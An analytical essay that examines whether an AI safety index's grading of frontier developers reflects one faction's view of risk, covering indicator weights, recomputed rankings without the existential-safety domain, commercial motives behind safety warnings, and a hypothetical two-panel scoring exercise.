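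The description of a top score can also favor one view of risk. To get an A in existential safety, a company needs a strategy with "quantitative safeguards and research plans for alignment and loss-of-control prevention". Suppose a developer had studied the arguments carefully and concluded that its small models could not escape anyone's control. It would have no such plan, so it would get nearly the same grade as a developer that had never considered the question. A more neutral standard for the top score would use the four questions for judging a questioning attitude, which don't depend on what the company concluded. Graders could still fail a company that dismissed the hazard without examining it.

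Weights are easier to overlook. The institute averages the six domain scores, so each domain counts for one sixth of the total. Existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten, so an average indicator counts for 1/24 of the total in existential safety and 1/60 in information sharing. If all 37 indicators counted equally, existential safety would make up 11% of the total instead of 17%. Safety frameworks and governance also have four indicators each, so the arrangement doesn't single out existential risk. Within each domain, the graders weight the indicators as they see fit.

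Weights can change a ranking even when no risk view is involved. The institute also rated the companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 items in five equally weighted groups. Anthropic scored 5.7 out of 10, Google 5.6 and OpenAI 5.4. One group has four items specific to AI, such as protection for staff who report breaches of the company's own safety framework. Without that group, the order would reverse, with OpenAI at 5.4, Google at 4.8 and Anthropic at 4.6. The ranking therefore depends on the decision to weight the groups equally, but this is not evidence of factional bias, because people with any view of AI risk could want those protections.

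Finally, a faction's views can enter an assessment through what it counts as evidence. For technical safety research, the institute counted publications relevant to extreme risks and left out papers on hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Anthropic had 46 publications on this count, Google DeepMind 40 and OpenAI 28, while four of the nine companies had none. A developer that had spent three years stopping its models from inventing drug doses could score zero, even though someone who puts present harms first would call that work central to safety.

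The graders also relied mostly on public documents, and only five of the companies answered the institute's survey. The institute admits that it often can't distinguish a company that discloses little from one that does little. This puts Chinese developers at a disadvantage, because they work under binding regulations and government standards and publish fewer voluntary promises. The institute gave its graders a guide to Chinese law to reduce the problem, but it was unsure whether draft laws or voluntary promises better predict what a company will do.

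### The ranking without existential safety

Critics of the Index might suspect that the existential-safety domain decides who comes out ahead. Readers can test this, although the institute publishes exact numbers only for the overall scores and letters for the domains. If *S* is a company's overall score and *E* its existential-safety score, then the average of the other five domains is:

(6*S* − *E*) / 5

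The institute appears to award a grade once a score reaches that grade's value, since an overall 2.66 earned a C+ (2.3) and not a B− (2.7). Anthropic's D+ in existential safety therefore means that *E* is at least 1.3 but below 1.7. With *S* = 2.66, Anthropic's average in the other five domains lies between (15.96 − 1.7) / 5 = 2.85 and (15.96 − 1.3) / 5 = 2.93.

| Company | Published score | Published grade | Score without existential safety | Grade without it |
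|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 2.85–2.93 | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 2.40–2.48 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 2.15–2.21 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 1.44–1.58 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | 0.92–1.06 | D− or D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | 0.90–1.04 | D− or D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 0.64–0.78 | F or D− |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 0.42–0.56 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 0.26–0.40 | F |

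Removing the domain raises the top two companies' grades by one step. It doesn't change the ranking, except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which were only 0.01 apart, could change places. So the domain makes the industry look worse, but it doesn't determine how developers rank against each other.

That result doesn't fully rule out that the Index encodes one faction's views. Some indicators in the other domains depend on the same view of risk. Information sharing, for example, includes the superintelligence statement and whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. The same panel also graded those domains, and a grader who thinks well of a company for one reason may grade it generously elsewhere.

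Another check is whether a company's opinions predict its grade. If they do, the graders may be rewarding agreement. Mistral fits this pattern, because the graders found its leaders the most dismissive of frontier risk and placed it last. Meta partly fits. It rose from sixth place to fourth as it began to discuss such risks, but it had also published a fuller safety framework and run more tests. xAI does not fit, because it failed even though its founder, Elon Musk, personally supported a strict Californian safety bill. The graders cited reports that people had used its chatbot to make sexual images of minors, as well as large gaps in its testing.

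The graders' individual scores would be more informative than either check, but the institute keeps them confidential. It could publish the spread of scores in each domain without naming anyone. If the seven graders agreed about governance but split over existential safety, readers would know that the existential safety grades depended on who was on the panel.

The evidence also ends on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in. In the next edition, the graders will have to judge incidents that nobody chose for grading, which will test them in a new way.

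### Who gains from the warnings

Other critics look at the companies' motives. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned that their most advanced systems were dangerous, and called for regulation and independent tests. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, published in the Los Angeles Times, the Associated Press asked what the companies stood to gain.

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thought the companies wanted to please investors before going public, and could use safety to make it harder for smaller rivals to compete. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk draws attention away from dangers that exist now, such as military systems that already kill people. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government agency that tests AI models, noted that the companies were not asking for more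 oversight from that agency and were promising to choose their own evaluators.

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer-protection regulator, was harsher. According to NDTV Profit, he said he would be "deeply suspicious" if AI companies asked for an exemption from competition law to coordinate on safety. He said they seemed to want barriers to entry, which "sure sounds like moat digging".

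The companies replied to some of this. Anthropic told the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the companies didn't need an exemption, and that airlines had often helped one another on safety.

Anthropic's reply shows consistency, but a company can also be consistent in wanting protection from rivals for several years. OpenAI's pause is better evidence, because the company gave something up. But the Index's graders noted that OpenAI had opposed California's SB 53 and backtracked on an Illinois bill within a month. None of the replies addresses Shoker's complaint that present harms get less attention.

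Safety rules can keep out competitors even when the danger is real. Suppose a compulsory culture assessment costs $10 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a developer with $50 billion in revenue, and 10% for one with $100 million. The large developer could sincerely support the rule and still benefit from it. An assessor can reduce the problem by scaling the assessment to the size of the company or the capability of its models, and should be wary of a large developer that argues against scaling it.

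Some people hold both suspicions at once. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, the AI governance researcher Kristy Loke says that companies calling for a slower pace have real safety concerns and also "some commercial anxiety", because cheaper Chinese models are catching up. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, also believes many of the fears are genuine, but doesn't want companies to form "a safety cartel".

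Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and fears that AI could kill everyone, told the Associated Press that the companies' talk was a way to dissipate political pressure. He and Shoker disagree about which dangers to prioritize, but both distrust the companies' warnings. So an assessor can't infer people's views on risk from their opinion of the companies, and shouldn't treat a developer's public warnings as evidence of a good or bad safety culture.

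### Answers to the charge

Every safety standard selects hazards. The NRC's traits direct reactor staff's attention to radioactive material and decay heat, and leave out the health of uranium miners. *Risk and Culture* itself asks whether we can know the risks we face, and its publisher's summary answers, "No, we cannot; but yes, we must act as if we do." So an assessor isn't at fault just for selecting hazards, but can be faulted if nobody authorized the selection or if the assessor hid it. Assessors can answer the charge of hiding it by publishing the list, who drew it up, and which hazards they considered and rejected.

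Legislatures can give an assessment's criteria authority, as they have done by listing hazards in law. Von Thun recommends the EU's AI Act partly because it gives people outside the largest companies a say in what is acceptable. The Future of Life Institute gave its graders relevant passages from European, Californian, New York and Illinois frameworks, but only as background. The institute says these frameworks support its existential-safety domain least, so that domain depends more on the authority of the institute and its panel.

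Having the authority to choose doesn't guarantee choosing well. Lobbyists influence legislatures, and elected leaders disagree with one another. President Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as "a hoax", while Senator Bernie Sanders and the conservative activist Steve Bannon, who agree on little else, both called for immediate action. Their agreement shows that the concern isn't confined to one party. It is weaker evidence that people with different views of AI risk share the concern, because people at opposite ends of politics can hold the same view of the risk.

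The best answer to the charge that an assessment encodes one faction's views would be a verdict that people with different views of risk reached separately. Reactions to David Robinson's resignation essay come fairly close. Mowshowitz, who fears that superintelligence could kill everyone, describes Robinson as not very worried about existential risk but agrees with him that OpenAI's safety culture is "horribly broken". OpenAI's Joshua Achiam called the core of the critique "substantial and correct", which is stronger evidence because he was conceding a fault in his employer.

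But they agreed on less than this suggests. Achiam accepted that AI companies lack professional safety engineering, but did not say the culture was broken. He thought practices that had worked a year earlier were no longer enough for today's models. Mowshowitz thought even the culture Robinson wants would be inadequate, because it is what OpenAI needed six months ago and would not cope with superintelligence.

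People can agree that a developer's precautions are inadequate without agreeing on what would be enough. Suppose three people think the precautions should score at least 4, 6 and 9 out of 10. If the precautions score 3, all three fail the developer. At 5, one person passes it, and at 8, two do. Agreement across risk views is therefore easiest to find when a developer is doing badly, and it tends to disappear as the developer improves. An assessor can use such agreement to defend a finding that a culture is not good enough, but will rarely have it to support a finding that a culture is good enough.

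The reactions were not independent either. Everyone had read the same essay and knew about the same incidents, and none of them spoke for people who think AI is a normal technology. A stronger test would have people with different views examine the developer separately and write down their findings before comparing them.

Achiam also vouched for Robinson by saying he hadn't arrived with "pre-formed opinions about existential risk". Some readers would probably have dismissed the same criticism from Mowshowitz. Discounting criticism because of its source is reasonable when readers have only the critic's verdict, but unfair when they can judge the argument itself, which is equally good whoever makes it. Suppose a worried grader criticizes every careless developer and 90% of careful ones. Criticism from that grader is only 1.1 times as likely for a careless developer as for a careful one. If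 a sceptical grader criticizes 60% of careless developers and 10% of careful ones, criticism is six times as likely for a careless developer. The worried grader's rare praise would be highly informative, because only careful developers receive it. Assessment teams should therefore include people whose views on risk would make the finding surprising, and publish their reasons as well as their verdict.

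### Two panels, two developers

An assessor can test directly whether views about risk influence an assessment by giving the same evidence to two panels with different views. In an invented example, developer X keeps its weights secret and stopped a training run after an ambiguous test result. Developer Y publishes its weights and continued training after a similar result. Panel A fears loss of control, and panel B fears that a few companies will control the technology. Both panels score each developer from 1 to 5.

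| | Panel A on X | Panel A on Y | Panel B on X | Panel B on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising concerns | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Correcting problems | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Questioning attitude | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Conservative decisions | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14 |
| Total without conservative decisions | 12 | 10 | 11 | 10 |

Panel A puts X well ahead, and panel B puts Y slightly ahead. If only one panel had done the scoring, readers would have taken its ranking as a fact about the two cultures. The gaps between the panels' scores add up to seven points, six of them on conservative decisions. Without that item, both panels put X first.

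Averaging the panels' scores hides their disagreement. X would get 15 and Y 12.5, mainly because panel A gave more extreme scores, so a panel could get its preferred result by exaggerating.

Assessors could also give the disputed item less weight. If it counts *w* times as much as each of the others, panel B's totals are 11 + 2*w* for X and 10 + 4*w* for Y. Panel B then prefers X when *w* is below 0.5, while panel A prefers X at any weight. So the two panels agree on the order if conservative decisions count for less than half as much as each of the other traits. Few people who care about safety would choose that weight for its own sake.

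Dropping the item altogether is even worse, because a developer's decisions about training and release are what eventually expose other people to harm. A company could welcome every concern, correct every small fault and then release something disastrous, and the shortened assessment would record only its good habits. Developers would also learn that their most contested decisions no longer affect their scores. If assessors always removed whatever the panels disputed, they would be left with traits that hardly depend on the hazard, and would mostly be rating how well a company treats its staff.

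Someone who has seen the scores can also cheat by dropping whichever item makes their preferred developer win. An assessor who plans to leave out disputed items should set the rule before seeing the scores. For example, the rule could exclude any item on which the panels differ by three points or more.

Publishing both sets of scores avoids these losses. Readers would see that both panels rate X better at correcting problems but disagree about whether its secrecy and its halted run were prudent. They could then read each panel's reasons and decide which they found more convincing.

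X, however, will advertise panel A's score, and Y will advertise panel B's. A regulator also has to act on the two scores. Suppose it requires a score of at least 3 for conservative decisions. X and Y both pass if a developer fails only when both panels score it below 3, and both fail if one low score is enough. The regulator therefore still has to decide how much disagreement to tolerate. Two panels also leave out anyone who holds a third view, such as people who put present harms first.

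A reasonable compromise is to publish one score for the traits on which the panels agree, alongside both panels' scores for conservative decisions and their reasons. The panels could also split the disputed item, since they might agree on whether each developer set its limits before seeing the test results even if they never agree on whether developers should publish model weights.

Repeating the exercise a year later would give better evidence of bias. Suppose that by then Y has set written limits, given a named person the power to stop a run, and used that power once, but still publishes its weights. If panel A's score for Y rises from 1 to 3, the panel is responding at least partly to what Y does. If the score stays at 1, panel A should have to explain what Y could do to earn a 2 while still publishing its weights.
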